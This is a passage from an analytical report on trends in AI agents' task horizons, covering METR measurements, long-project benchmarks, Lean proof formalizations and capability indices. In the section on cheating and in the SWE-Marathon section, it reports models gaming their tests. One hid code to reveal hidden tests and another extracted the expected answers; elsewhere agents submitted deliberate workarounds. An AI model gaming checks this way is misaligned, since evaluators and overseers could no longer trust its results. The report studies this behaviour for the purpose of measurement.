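The table supports the claim that progress on these tasks has sped up. The 95% interval for the doubling time since 2023 is 107 to 161 days, well below seven months. The size of the speed-up depends on the period used. The 196-day doubling time is 1.5 times as long as the 131-day one and 2.2 times as long as the 89-day one. The higher ratio is based on less than two years of models, and METR gives no margin of error for it.

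Later data have confirmed the middle row. According to Metavert, which read the data file in October, the doubling time since 2023 is 129 days (interval 104 to 158) with the models of early 2026 included. *The Customer Is the Builder* (Malo, Yu and Qiu, 2026), a study of whether companies will write their own software, gets the same figure from the public data. Favaro and Clark's "roughly every four months" is therefore a fair summary of the series.

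### A forecast check

A year of data is enough to test the older, slower trend, in which horizons double every seven months. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, has a horizon of about 60 minutes in the revised series. On that trend, a leading model a year later should reach 60 × 2^(12/7) ≈ 197 minutes, or 3.3 hours. Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, had a measured horizon of about 12 hours, 3.7 times the forecast. The increase from one hour to 12 is about 3.6 doublings in a year, or one every 102 days.

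Opus 4.6 is a favorable choice, as the values for its contemporaries show. Metavert lists these horizons, with 95% intervals in brackets:

| Model | Released | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4.9 h (2.7–10.4) | 49 min (21–105) |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 5.9 h (3.3–13.6) | 66 min (32–132) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12.0 h (5.3–60.6) | 70 min (27–170) |
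| Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 2026 | 6.4 h (3.9–11.6) | 90 min (52–159) |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 5.7 h (3.1–12.8) | 54 min (24–109) |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | April 2026 | 17.4 h (8.5–55.1) | 3.1 h (1.6–6.7) |

Gemini 3.1 Pro came out in the same month as Opus 4.6 and reached 6.4 hours, which is one doubling every 136 days since Claude 3.7 Sonnet. That is still twice the seven-month forecast, compared with almost four times for Opus 4.6. Kwa and colleagues had noticed that models from 2024 alone gave a doubling time of 143 days. At that rate, the forecast for February 2026 would have been 5.9 hours, close to what Google's and OpenAI's models achieved. The team had little confidence in the recent trend at the time because it was based on only seven frontier models.

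In the same table, growth over a few months of releases varies too much to establish a trend. The horizon more than tripled in about five months from Opus 4.5 to Mythos Preview, a doubling time of under three months, but did not grow from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4. The intervals for Opus 4.5 and Mythos Preview overlap, although errors tend to push all models' horizons in the same direction, so comparisons between models are somewhat more reliable than the intervals suggest.

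### Where the tasks run out

On May 8, 2026, METR reported a result of "at least 16 hours" for Mythos Preview, with an interval of 8.5 to 55 hours, and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. Only five of the 228 tasks take a person that long, and none takes more than 30 hours. If a model succeeds at most of the tasks, the suite provides little evidence of the task length at which its success rate falls below one half.

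The 50% horizon then depends heavily on results from tasks much shorter or longer than the horizon itself. METR (2026) demonstrates this with Opus 4.6 in a March note on statistical choices. The researcher changed the data so that the model succeeded in every attempt at tasks shorter than 15 minutes. Although this made the model's record strictly better, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to nine, while its 80% horizon almost doubled to more than two hours. The occasional failures on easy tasks had made the fitted curve shallower, so it fell to 50% at a longer task length.

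Errors in the task lengths probably also inflate the horizons of the strongest models, because many of the tasks that appear longest are likely shorter than recorded. By the note's estimate, 80% of individual human timings fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of the researchers' own estimates fall within a factor of four. To correct for the inflation, the researcher added more error, measured how much the horizon grew, and extrapolated back to zero error. The method is rough, and the researcher warns against relying on the exact results.

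| Treatment of the data | Opus 4.6's 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| Standard method | 11 h 59 min |
| Every attempt at tasks under 15 minutes counted as a success | about 9 h |
| Corrected for errors in task lengths | 7 h 38 min |
| Only tasks that are not public | 7 h 11 min |
| Only tasks that are not public, and corrected for errors | 5 h 20 min |

The large drop without the public tasks most likely occurs because the suite is small enough for a handful of tasks to move the result by hours. Almost all of the drop comes from a few of the machine-learning research problems, including one that Opus 4.5 had never solved and Opus 4.6 always solved. The drop could also be a sign of contamination, but Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and simple checks found no sign that the model had memorized these problems. Opus 4.6 also does well on other work of the same type.

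On March 3, 2026, METR corrected a mistake in its fitting procedure that had made recent models' curves too shallow and raised their 50% horizons. The correction lowered those horizons by up to 20%. METR had first estimated Opus 4.6's 50% horizon at about 14.5 hours.

Most of these changes reduce the horizon, but it stays within the published interval of 5.3 to 60.6 hours or very close to its lower end. They barely affect Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the starting point of the forecast check. Even 5 hours 20 minutes is 60% above the 3.3 hours expected from a seven-month doubling time. Progress in this period was therefore faster than the old trend, although the 12-hour figure probably overstates the difference.

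### How the choice of tasks moves the trend

When METR revised its task suite in January, its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, and its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, although the models had not changed. The new tasks were somewhat harder for the older models and easier for the newer ones, relative to the time people need, and this alone made growth look faster. Time horizons since 2024 grew about tenfold a year on the old tasks and about 17-fold on the new ones. The two rates are based on mostly the same models. METR considers the new suite an improvement but accepts that it may measure a slightly different trend.

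The revision also increased the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31, which helped narrow the intervals. The upper limit for Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 times the central estimate to 2.3 times. But people completed only five of the 31 tasks under timed conditions, and the lengths of the other 26 are estimates. Those estimates matter for judging whether progress is accelerating, because only recent models have horizons in that range.

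A plausible error in the estimated lengths of a few dozen tasks could account for much of the recent speed-up but almost none of the long-run growth. If the long tasks really take half as long as the researchers think, and the lengths of the short ones are right, Opus 4.6's horizon would be about six hours, and the doubling time over the year since Claude 3.7 Sonnet would be 141 days instead of 102. Over the seven years since GPT-2, the same error would remove only one of about 14 doublings, raising the average doubling time from 178 days to 191.

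METR's note on limitations also distinguishes the long-run trend from the pace in 2025. It defends the long-run slope because the task lengths span a factor of roughly 10,000, so moderate errors barely change it. But it relays a colleague's warning that a consistent error in the lengths of long tasks could distort the apparent acceleration in 2025.

### Models that cheat on long tasks

METR uses language models and keywords to search its records for reward hacking, and several people then review the suspicious runs. It normally counts a cheating attempt as a failure. This had a modest effect until June 2026, when METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any public model it had evaluated with its usual agent software.

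In one case, the model hid code in a trial submission that would reveal the hidden tests. In another, it extracted source code containing the expected answer. The measured horizon depends almost entirely on how the evaluators treat such attempts, as METR (2026) shows in its report on the model:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 h | 5–40 h |
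| Leave out | 71 h | 13–11,400 h |
| Count as successes | more than 270 h | not given |

Counting a cheating attempt as a failure may understate the model's ability, because the model might have been able to solve the task honestly. Leaving such attempts out removes all the evidence from several of the most informative long tasks, and the upper limit of the resulting interval is more than five years of full-time human work. Counting them as successes credits the model with work it did not do. METR does not regard any of the three figures as a robust measurement.

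GPT-5.6 Sol is no better than Opus 4.6 was four months earlier if we use the first figure, but its horizon is more than 20 times as long if we use the last. The same runs could therefore suggest that progress had stopped or that it had sped up enormously. The evaluators concluded that the model was not far ahead of its rivals, based on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared with them. That is sensible, but because they used the trend to interpret the model's results, those results can't also be evidence for the trend.

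OpenAI's lawyers and communications staff had to approve the report before publication. METR says their review did not change the report's conclusions or tone, but acknowledges that OpenAI could have blocked conclusions that depended on confidential information.

Nguyen and Fithian, writing in October 2026, describe METR's public plot as ending with Claude Mythos in May, and METR lists Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 among recent models without a time horizon. The doubling times therefore do not cover the models that OpenAI and Anthropic released in the autumn, including GPT-6 Astra, which Brockman described as the start of the AGI era.

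### Tidy tasks and messy work

Every task in the suite is self-contained and has clear instructions, and software can grade the result. Most paid work lacks at least one of these features. To see how much this matters, Kwa and colleagues scored their longer tasks on 16 signs of messiness, such as whether resources are limited or the situation changes during the task. Among tasks of the same length, models did worse on the messier ones. They struggled most where they got no clear feedback or had to seek out information they weren't given.

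Success rates on the messier half still improved about as fast as those on the tidier half, with no sign of a plateau. This is the best reply to the objection, because if messiness lowers every model's horizon by the same proportion, the doubling time doesn't change. But the comparison covers models only up to early 2025, and much of the rapid growth came later. Even the messier test problems are also only somewhat messy, and tidier than ordinary work at a software company.

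One reason to expect that the gap has grown is that labs now train models extensively on tasks a computer can grade, and every task in the suite is of that type. METR concedes in its note that test designers can avoid overestimating real-world performance only by making gradable tasks more realistic than the labs' own, which is hard. When METR judged agents' work as a whole instead of relying on automatic tests, performance dropped substantially.

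Results on other sets of tasks vary more than the chart's smooth line suggests. On SWE-bench Verified, Kwa and colleagues found a doubling time of about 70 days, half what they found on their own suite over a similar period. They suspected that the SWE-bench time estimates were too low for the easiest problems, which would make early models look weaker and growth look faster. OpenAI found no correlation between the price of a freelance programming job and a model's chance of completing it, although better-paid jobs presumably take longer. METR's note acknowledges having no explanation for this.

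### Horizons at 80% and above

A company that wants to hand over work without checking every result needs a success rate well above 50%. For the six models from Opus 4.5 to Mythos Preview, the 80% horizon is only a tenth to a quarter as long as the 50% horizon. Opus 4.6 succeeds half the time on 12-hour tasks, but it reaches an 80% success rate only on tasks of 70 minutes or less.

The models also rank differently at the 80% level. Gemini 3.1 Pro has about half the 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 but a longer 80% horizon. Opus 4.6 more than doubled its predecessor's 50% horizon, but the 80% horizon rose only from 49 to 70 minutes, well within the margin of error. The 80% figures alone show modest progress in February 2026 and a big jump with Mythos Preview in April.

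In the 2025 paper, the 80% horizon doubled every 204 days and the 50% horizon every 207, which is usually taken to mean that higher reliability comes later but improves at the same rate. The agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because both numbers come from one curve with two adjustable values and so are not independent measurements. Better results on very long tasks can even lower a model's 80% horizon. The 80% figures are probably also too low, since METR found that other reasonable curves raise them by up to 100% for recent models.

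METR cannot yet measure 99% horizons. It estimates that doing so would take about 300 highly varied tasks in each range of task lengths, with faults in far fewer than 1% of them. If 2% of the tasks were broken, no model could score above 98%, and every model's calculated 99% horizon would be zero. Yet some jobs are worth automating only at success rates of 98% or more, because failures have serious consequences or mistakes are hard to spot.

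For similar reasons, a doubled horizon does not double the amount of work AI can take over. A stronger agent may need help half as often, but its remaining failures will probably be more complicated and take a person longer to fix.

### Equal multiples are not equal steps

Measuring progress by doubling time assumes that every doubling is the same amount of progress. Nguyen and Fithian tested this assumption using 26 models' results on the 228 tasks. They used item-response theory, a technique from educational testing that estimates how hard each question is and how able each student is from the pattern of right and wrong answers. This let them compare each task's estimated difficulty for AI with the time people need to finish it.

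A task's difficulty rises fairly steadily with the logarithm of the time it takes a human, except between about two and 30 minutes, where it hardly rises. A model that can do three-minute tasks therefore needs only a little more ability to do 30-minute ones. Going from 30 minutes to five hours, also a tenfold increase, is much harder. A curve that allowed for the flat stretch predicted results on unseen tasks better than a straight line on all 12 of the statisticians' measures. The improvement came mostly from models with horizons of two to 15 minutes.

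GPT-4's horizon of about three and a half minutes falls in the flat stretch, and the trends since 2023 and since 2024 both start there. But the apparent acceleration seems to be more than an effect of models crossing this easy stretch. Nguyen and Fithian also calculated each model's overall ability, without converting it to hours, and found that these values match the published horizons almost perfectly once both are on the same scale. The standard method can't fit the flat stretch, so in practice it measures ability more closely than task length. The rise in the chart is therefore also a rise in ability, and Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that it is exponential. The horizons are less reliable, however, as literal times in minutes, particularly for models of the GPT-4 era.

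Kwa and colleagues extended their trend to a horizon of one month, or 167 working hours, partly because new employees start to be useful after about that long. They expected AI to reach that horizon between mid-2028 and mid-2031. Getting there from Opus 4.6's 12 hours would take 3.8 more doublings. If each doubling took 129 days, AI would reach the one-month horizon in mid-2027. If each took 196 days, it would do so in early 2028.

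Both dates assume that difficulty keeps rising with task length beyond 30 hours in the same way as it does below. No task in the suite can confirm this, and Nguyen and Fithian see nothing to prevent the curve from turning flat or steep again. AI would then complete month-long tasks sooner than extrapolated if the curve flattened, or later if it steepened.

The doubling time may also change. According to METR's note, there is a good argument that an AGI would have an infinite time horizon, since no task would be too long for it. If so, growth must at some point become faster than exponential. An exponential curve fitted the data up to March 2025 much better than a curve that reaches infinity at a fixed date, so those data didn't indicate when this might happen.

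It is also unclear what a horizon of months would mean. Most projects of that length involve other people, but in METR's tasks nobody answers questions or changes the requirements halfway through. METR's method therefore cannot show whether an AI with a three-year horizon could do the whole job alone or could only replace an employee who gets regular feedback from a manager.

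## Software projects that take people days, weeks or months

METR's longest tasks take a person about 30 hours, and its measurements become unreliable above 16 hours. Evidence about longer work comes from benchmarks that use whole projects and from companies that assign teams of agents to one very large project. Agents fail at most of the benchmark projects, yet a team of them wrote a 13-million-line mathematical proof in 11 days. Much of this difference depends on whether the agents can detect mistakes as they work.

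### Whole projects in one attempt

*SWE-Marathon* (Desai, Hu and colleagues, 2026) sets agents 20 projects that would take an expert an estimated 40 to 400 hours, or one to ten working weeks. One is to rewrite Kubernetes, a system for managing servers, in another programming language, and another is to build a working copy of the chat service Slack. The agent gets a description of the result and usually some tests it can run freely. It has between two and ten hours but isn't told the limit. The project is then graded pass or fail on stricter hidden tests, of which there are about 3,600 for the Kubernetes project.

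Thirteen combinations of model and agent software each made five attempts at every project, and none succeeded more than 30% of the time. This is compatible with METR's results. If the fitted curve for Claude Opus 4.6 holds beyond 30 hours, the model would succeed about 33% of the time on a 40-hour task and 11% on a 400-hour one. The newest models tested were GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, and scores have changed since. *Marathoner* (2026) reports that a model with only nine billion parameters, trained for very long tasks, beat Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro on this benchmark.

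In 10% of attempts, the agent submitted work with a deliberate workaround for the tests. The rate was 26% for GPT-5.5 and 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.7. The benchmark's defenses caught every case the researchers identified, but with weaker defenses, the best scores could have nearly doubled.

A single attempt can cost hundreds of dollars, still far less than weeks of an expert's pay. A customer could afford several failed attempts for each success if a reliable check could show which ones had succeeded. Desai and colleagues had to build such a check for every project.

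### When agents build on their own code

Developers also have to change real software in ways that nobody planned for. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) tests this with 36 problems divided into 196 stages. In one problem, the agent writes a tool that searches Python files. Later stages add JavaScript and C++, then searches by code structure, then automatic fixes, then three more languages. An agent that writes every part of the first version only for Python has to rewrite much of it later. At each stage, the agent sees the new requirements and its own earlier code, but not the tests or its earlier conversation.

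A stage counts as solved only if the program passes all the new tests and all those from earlier stages. The best model, GPT-5.5, solved 29 stages (14.8%). It passed all the new tests in 28.1% of stages and the tests of core features in 66.8%. No model completed a whole problem.

Orlanski and colleagues also measured the quality of the code. They give each function a weight,

weight = *C* · √*L*,

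where *L* is its number of lines and *C* its cyclomatic complexity, the number of independent paths through it. "Erosion" is the share of the total weight in functions whose complexity exceeds 10. It rises when an agent keeps adding special cases to one function instead of reorganizing the program. In one run, Opus 4.7 expanded a program's main function from 38 lines to 240 over eight stages. "Verbosity" is the share of lines that are duplicates or match known wasteful patterns.

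Erosion rose in 77% of the agents' runs and verbosity in 75.5%. Erosion averaged 0.68 in the agents' code and 0.34 in 473 open-source projects written mainly by people, though it also rose over time in 53% of those projects. The agents' code got worse about five times as fast per stage as the human code did between sampled revisions, but this comparison is rough because a stage and the gap between two revisions can contain very different amounts of work.

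Instructions helped more than these averages suggest. When the researchers told GPT-5.5 which bad habits to avoid, its erosion fell from 0.49 to 0.21, well below the human average. But with those instructions it solved only 9.2% of the stages, and such instructions generally did not stop the decline from one stage to the next. The models can therefore write tidier code, at least at the start of a project, but doing so did not make them better at meeting changing requirements.

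### How small errors compound

Agents would often fail at long projects even if no single step were hard. If each of *n* steps succeeds independently with probability *p*, and nobody repairs a failed step, the project succeeds with probability *p*ⁿ. At 99% per step, a 100-step project succeeds about 37% of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37), and a 1,000-step project almost never does.

The same formula shows why modest improvements can look dramatic. If an agent's success rate per step rises from 99% to 99.5%, its error rate halves, and the length of project it can finish half the time doubles from 69 steps to about 138. A steadily doubling time horizon may therefore require only that the error rate keep halving.

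Peng, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking the Residual*, argue that researchers should subtract this effect before they blame a failure on the length of a task. An agent that makes each of four repairs with 80% success should complete all four 0.8⁴ ≈ 41% of the time. If it manages only 10%, something else has gone wrong. They call the gap the horizon residual:

residual = ln(expected success / observed success).

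To get the expected success rate for a whole project, testers start the agent at each stage from a correct version of the earlier work, then multiply the success rates of the stages. Here the expected rate is 0.41 and the actual rate is 0.10, so the residual, which is the natural log of their ratio, is ln(0.41/0.10) ≈ 1.41. The residual doesn't show why the agent did worse than expected. The agent's own earlier mistakes might be in the way, or it might have lost track of the goal in a long record of its work.

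SlopCodeBench's most striking result, zero complete solutions out of 36, is about what this compounding alone predicts, which makes it much less significant. Problems there average 5.4 stages. At GPT-5.5's success rate of 28.1% per stage, a rough calculation gives about a one-in-a-thousand chance of completing an average problem, and only a 2% chance of completing even a three-stage problem.

Other benchmarks do show an extra drop in success when agents have to build on their own work. Peng and colleagues cite ChainSWE, in which agents fix a series of bugs in one project. They fixed 58.9% when each bug came with correct earlier code, and 36.5% when they had to work on top of their own changes. Nearly half of the later failures were on bugs that the same systems could fix from correct code. In SWE-Milestone, agents scored about 80% or more on separate milestones, but the best score on a continuous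 project was 38%. No study that Peng and colleagues reviewed makes their full comparison, so the size of the extra drop is still uncertain.

### What changes when agents can repair mistakes

The formula *p*ⁿ applies only if every error is fatal, which is rarely true in programming. If an agent makes an error in 1% of steps but notices and fixes nine out of ten errors, only 0.1% of steps end in failure, and the chance of finishing 100 steps rises from 37% to 90%.

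A reliable outside checker changes the result even more. An agent that gets each step right only half the time has practically no chance of finishing 100 steps without repairs. If a checker rejects every wrong attempt and the agent has ten independent tries per step, it finishes (1 − 0.5¹⁰)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 91% of the time. In practice, tries are not fully independent, since a model that misunderstands a step may repeat its mistake. But with a good checker, retrying can make up for much of the accuracy that a long project would otherwise require.

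When agents fail, they have often overlooked evidence that they were wrong. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) examined 95 failed runs by teams of agents, mostly on research questions, using Claude to trace each error. The error typically occurred in the first fifth of the run. In 72% of the runs, the record contained evidence against the error before the failure, and in 88% of those runs no agent acted on it. Because the sample includes only failures, it can't show how often agents repair their errors, but it does show that the information they need is often already in the record.

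*The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers, similarly concludes that models do not reliably correct their own reasoning without outside evidence. It adds that the software around a model often does more than the model itself to limit the length of tasks it can finish.

### Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days

Mathematical proofs can be checked exceptionally well by computer. In the programming language Lean, a person or an AI writes out every step of a proof, and a small program verifies the logic. In August 2026, dozens of Claude agents used Lean to write the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that no positive whole numbers satisfy *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ when *n* is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles had published a proof in 1995, so the agents were translating known mathematics into Lean. Anthropic says people had expected the translation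 to take years.

Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* reports that during the successful run, humans occasionally commented on priorities or gave encouragement, but wrote no mathematics and only one line of Lean, the statement of the theorem. The agents checked one another's work. On the third day, for instance, one agent pointed out a false assumption in another's plan, and the second agent dropped the plan.

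The human contribution before the run mattered more. In earlier attempts, the agents lost track of the state of the project and stopped working together effectively. The effort succeeded after it switched to Prove2Me, a platform built with help from DAPLab (2026), a group at Columbia University. The platform maps which statements depend on which, so agents can see what remains to be proved.

Lean accepted the proof, two independent programs checked it, and one of them confirmed that it proves the right theorem. That makes its correctness about as certain as software can make it. But the code, as written, is not good enough for Lean's community library.

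The model wrote about six billion tokens, the word fragments AI companies use to bill for text. At the $40 per million output tokens listed in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026), that would cost $240,000. This is an estimate, because the model was internal and had no public price. It also leaves out the text the model read. In SWE-Marathon, input made up over 99% of all tokens, although providers charge less per token for input than for output.

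In November, Anthropic repeated the proof in 28.7 hours with 1,000 agents, no researcher steering them and a third of the output. The launch announcement for Fable 5.2 describes this simply as a proof in 30 hours. But *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) explains that the agents started with a list of 60 statements to prove, the necessary definitions and 47 proved lemmas from the first run. Because of this head start, the drop from 11 days to 28.7 hours does not measure how much the model improved. The rerun is better evidence that a team of agents can stay organized with ordinary tools, in this case a shared database.

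### A larger proof and a compiler

Axiom Math took on an even longer proof, the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. About 100 mathematicians wrote the original, which is roughly 15,000 pages long. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) reports that dozens of agents produced 43.1 million lines of Lean in 24 days. Lean again checked every step. The work exposed 34 notable problems in the published record, including one that required proving a major theorem a different way.

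This project had much more human direction than the Fermat run. Axiom's engineers and mathematicians directed the agents throughout and gave them an initial blueprint of the proof. *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean* (Cureton, Ilin et al.) lists 31 human contributors.

In February 2026, the Anthropic researcher Nicholas Carlini set 16 agents running Claude Opus 4.6 to write a C compiler, a program that turns code written in the language C into instructions a computer can run. Carlini reports in *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* that the 100,000-line program cost $20,000 to produce. Ars Technica's *Sixteen Claude AI agents working together created a new C compiler* (2026) reports that the work took two weeks.

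According to *Link*, a short blog summary by sahilds1 (2026), Carlini did not direct the agents while they worked, but he built the tests and feedback they relied on. The compiler can build a working version of the Linux operating system and several large databases, which is a demanding practical test. But it has faults that Carlini could not fix, and the programs it produces run slower than those from GCC, the standard free compiler, even with GCC's optimizations turned off. In a review quoted in Willison's *The Claude C Compiler*, the compiler expert Chris Lattner called it "a competent textbook implementation."

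### What one success can prove

These projects show that AI agents can sustain weeks of coherent technical work, and the proofs are correct. But a single success is weak evidence of how often agents succeed. Companies choose which projects to publicize, and the Fermat proof followed failed attempts. Repeated trials can measure reliability. SWE-Marathon, for example, gives each system five tries at a task much like Carlini's, writing a C compiler in the same language.

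All three projects also had a fixed goal, a large body of earlier human work to draw on, and an automatic check that agents could run thousands of times. Most software has users who change their minds and faults that no test covers. Kevin Buzzard, who holds a five-year grant to formalize Fermat's Last Theorem, makes a similar distinction within mathematics. He says in The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* that we learn nothing about mathematics from the result, only what formalization can now do.

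Agents also work together more easily on this sort of goal. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) finds that agents cooperate well when they can treat one another as tools with clear inputs and outputs, but struggle as long-lived peers with their own goals and no clear hierarchy.

AI research contains both kinds of work. One SWE-Marathon task is to speed up a component of AlphaFold 3, an AI system that predicts the structure of proteins. A program can time the result within seconds, so agents can easily attempt such a task many times. Researchers can also measure whether a new training method still helps in a much larger model, but each test may take weeks and a great deal of computing power, so an agent cannot make up for poor judgment with thousands of tries.

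## Whether AI progress as a whole has sped up

Capability indices can show whether AI is improving faster overall or only at programming. The main one, Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* (ECI), covers models from all the leading developers. Anthropic keeps its own version, the AECI, which adds internal benchmarks. Progress sped up in 2024 on Epoch's index and in late 2025 on Anthropic's. The difference matters because AI could do far less to help its developers in 2024 than in late 2025.

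### How tests from different years share one scale

Most benchmarks saturate too quickly to compare GPT-4 with GPT-6 Astra. The ECI compares such distant models by linking them through intermediate models that were tested on some of the older benchmarks and some of the newer ones. Epoch AI developed the method with researchers from Google DeepMind. It draws on more than three dozen benchmarks and uses at least four scores for each model.

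The calculation is a form of item-response theory, the technique that Nguyen and Fithian applied to METR's tasks. Each model has an ability *C*. Each benchmark has a difficulty *D* and a steepness *α*, which sets how sharply scores rise with ability. If *p* is the model's score on the benchmark, then

ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *α*(*C* − *D*).

A computer finds the values that best reproduce all the known scores. Suppose two benchmarks both have a steepness of 1, and a model scores 50% on the older one and 10% on the newer. The newer benchmark is then ln 9 ≈ 2.2 units harder. If a later model scores 50% on the newer benchmark, its ability is 2.2 units above the first model's, so it should score about 90% on the older benchmark, even if nobody has tested it there. Linking two benchmarks through a single model can be misleading, as the scores on two versions of Terminal-Bench showed, but the ECI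 combines evidence from many models.

Epoch sets the scores of Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150 on its index and scores every other model relative to those two, as the website Globaia explains. Only the differences between scores are meaningful, and earlier scores can shift by a few points when Epoch recalculates the index.

The choice of 130 and 150 does not affect an acceleration factor, because stretching the whole scale multiplies the old and new slopes by the same number. But a scale can also stretch one end more than the other. If a point near the top represents less improvement than a point lower down, recent progress will look faster than it was. The statistician cannot determine from the scores alone how much improvement a point represents at each end, and so has to make an assumption about it.

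*Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) describes a new version of the index with better-founded margins of error. The new version also lets analysts compare two models directly. For example, *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reports a 72% probability that GPT-6 Astra is more capable than Claude Opus 5.5. The new method moved the scores of models stronger than GPT-4 by only about one point on average, too little to create or remove the trends at issue.

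### Estimating a change of slope

Instead of fitting separate lines to two periods, an analyst can fit one line with a bend in it to the scores over time *t*:

score(*t*) = *a* + *b* · *t* + *c* · max(0, *t* − *T*).

Before the break date *T*, the last term is zero and scores rise by *b* points a year. After it, they rise by *b* + *c* points a year, so the acceleration factor is (*b* + *c*) / *b*.

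A bent line always fits at least as well as a straight one because it has more values to adjust, so the analyst has to check that the fit improves by more than chance would explain. The break date also matters, because if it falls just before one very strong model, that model largely determines the new slope.

Anthropic published a clear example in the spring of 2026, after announcing Claude Mythos Preview. With the trend split at Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, growth on the AECI rose from 15.5 points a year to 28.8, a factor of 1.9. With the split at Opus 4.6, released less than three months later, growth rose from 15.7 to 67.4, a factor of 4.3. Moving the split hardly changed the slope before it but more than doubled the slope after it, because the later slope was based on about two months of releases. Opus 4.7 came out nine days after Mythos Preview, and its score was back on the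 earlier trend line.

### The speed-up of 2024

Epoch AI at first dated the acceleration in the ECI to April 2024. The best score rose by about 8 points a year before then and about 15 points a year afterward. Epoch warns that the scores of models from before 2023, which partly determine the slower rate, are very uncertain.

Epoch AI now links the change to reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. In its current figures, the best score has risen by a steady 14 points a year since the first reasoning model appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for the older kind of model. The ratio is now 2.3 instead of 1.9, but Epoch used to compare two periods and now compares two kinds of model.

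Epoch AI found a speed-up on three of the four measures it tested. On the fourth, an index built from a machine learning test called WeirdML V2, a single straight line fit best, meaning a steady pace. The test allows models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Epoch suggests that recent reinforcement learning, which trains models by trial and error, has not focused on such conditions. Epoch also had only about a year of WeirdML data from before reasoning models, so it could easily have missed a speed-up.

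The three measures that accelerated mostly cover programming and mathematics, where software can check the answers and where labs have deliberately tried to improve their models. The evidence for a speed-up in 2024 is therefore strong for those fields but weak for other intellectual work. AI assistance is unlikely to have caused the speed-up, because Anthropic's best model in March 2024 could only manage software tasks of about four minutes.

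Growth in the ECI may have started to speed up again in the autumn of 2026. A line rising by 14 points a year from OpenAI's o3, which scored 147 in April 2025, reaches about 166 in early September 2026 and 169 by November 9. GPT-6 Astra scored 169 on its release in September, about three points above that line, and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 on November 9, about five points above it. These records were ahead of the trend by roughly two and four months of progress at the usual pace. Epoch's margin of error for o3 alone is about a point and a half either way. Bogaart and colleagues note that AI's contributions to research could accelerate progress, but they call the score for Fable 5.2 "just one data point."

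### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

The most detailed evidence about 2026 is in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR had the equivalent of about 2.5 full-time employees at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29. They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment but used Anthropic's models for free, mostly for data analysis.

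Anthropic could decline individual requests, but METR got more access than it had expected. It saw scores for unreleased models and talked to researchers who could explain them. Brinsa (2026) points out in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that METR neither asked for nor received access to the models themselves. Its analysis therefore depends on Anthropic's measurements of them.

Most of the team concluded that, as of October 2026, Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The team said a factor nearer 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised it. The main public support is the AECI, on which scores rose after October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

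At that rate, a year's gain would earlier have taken 12 × 1.9 ≈ 23 months. The same multiplication shows how much the other estimates differ:

| Estimate | Acceleration factor | Months the past year's gain would earlier have taken |
|---|---|---|
| METR's main analysis of the AECI | 1.9 | 23 |
| 95% interval of the main analysis | 1.5–2.8 | 18–34 |
| Other analysis choices | 1.1–2.9 | 13–35 |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 | 17 |
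| METR's overall judgment | about 2 | about 24 |

The 95% interval accounts only for error in the individual models' scores. It does not account for the choice of models or the assumption about how difficulty is distributed across tasks. That assumption determines how much improvement a point represents at each end of the scale. Under alternative assumptions, the factor ranges from 1.1, which would mean almost no speed-up, to 2.9, and METR found that most of the alternatives fit the data about equally well. The AECI makes a substantial acceleration likely, but METR's confidence in a factor of about two also rests on evidence that is not public.

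### A faster field or one company catching up

METR's estimate falls to 1.4 when it includes models from all developers. According to Bot Mutiny, METR gives two possible reasons. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, which would mean part of the apparent speed-up is not real. Or Anthropic's models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models, so that including them distorts the comparison and 1.9 is the better estimate for Anthropic.

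Scores on the ordinary ECI give some support to the idea that Anthropic started from a slow base. A post in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread by a pseudonymous writer, breaks the index down by company. It was written after METR's report. The 2024 speed-up came from OpenAI, whose models then dominated the top of the index. Anthropic's scores did not speed up that year. They rose at a fairly steady rate until late 2025, and then at a fairly steady rate about twice as high.

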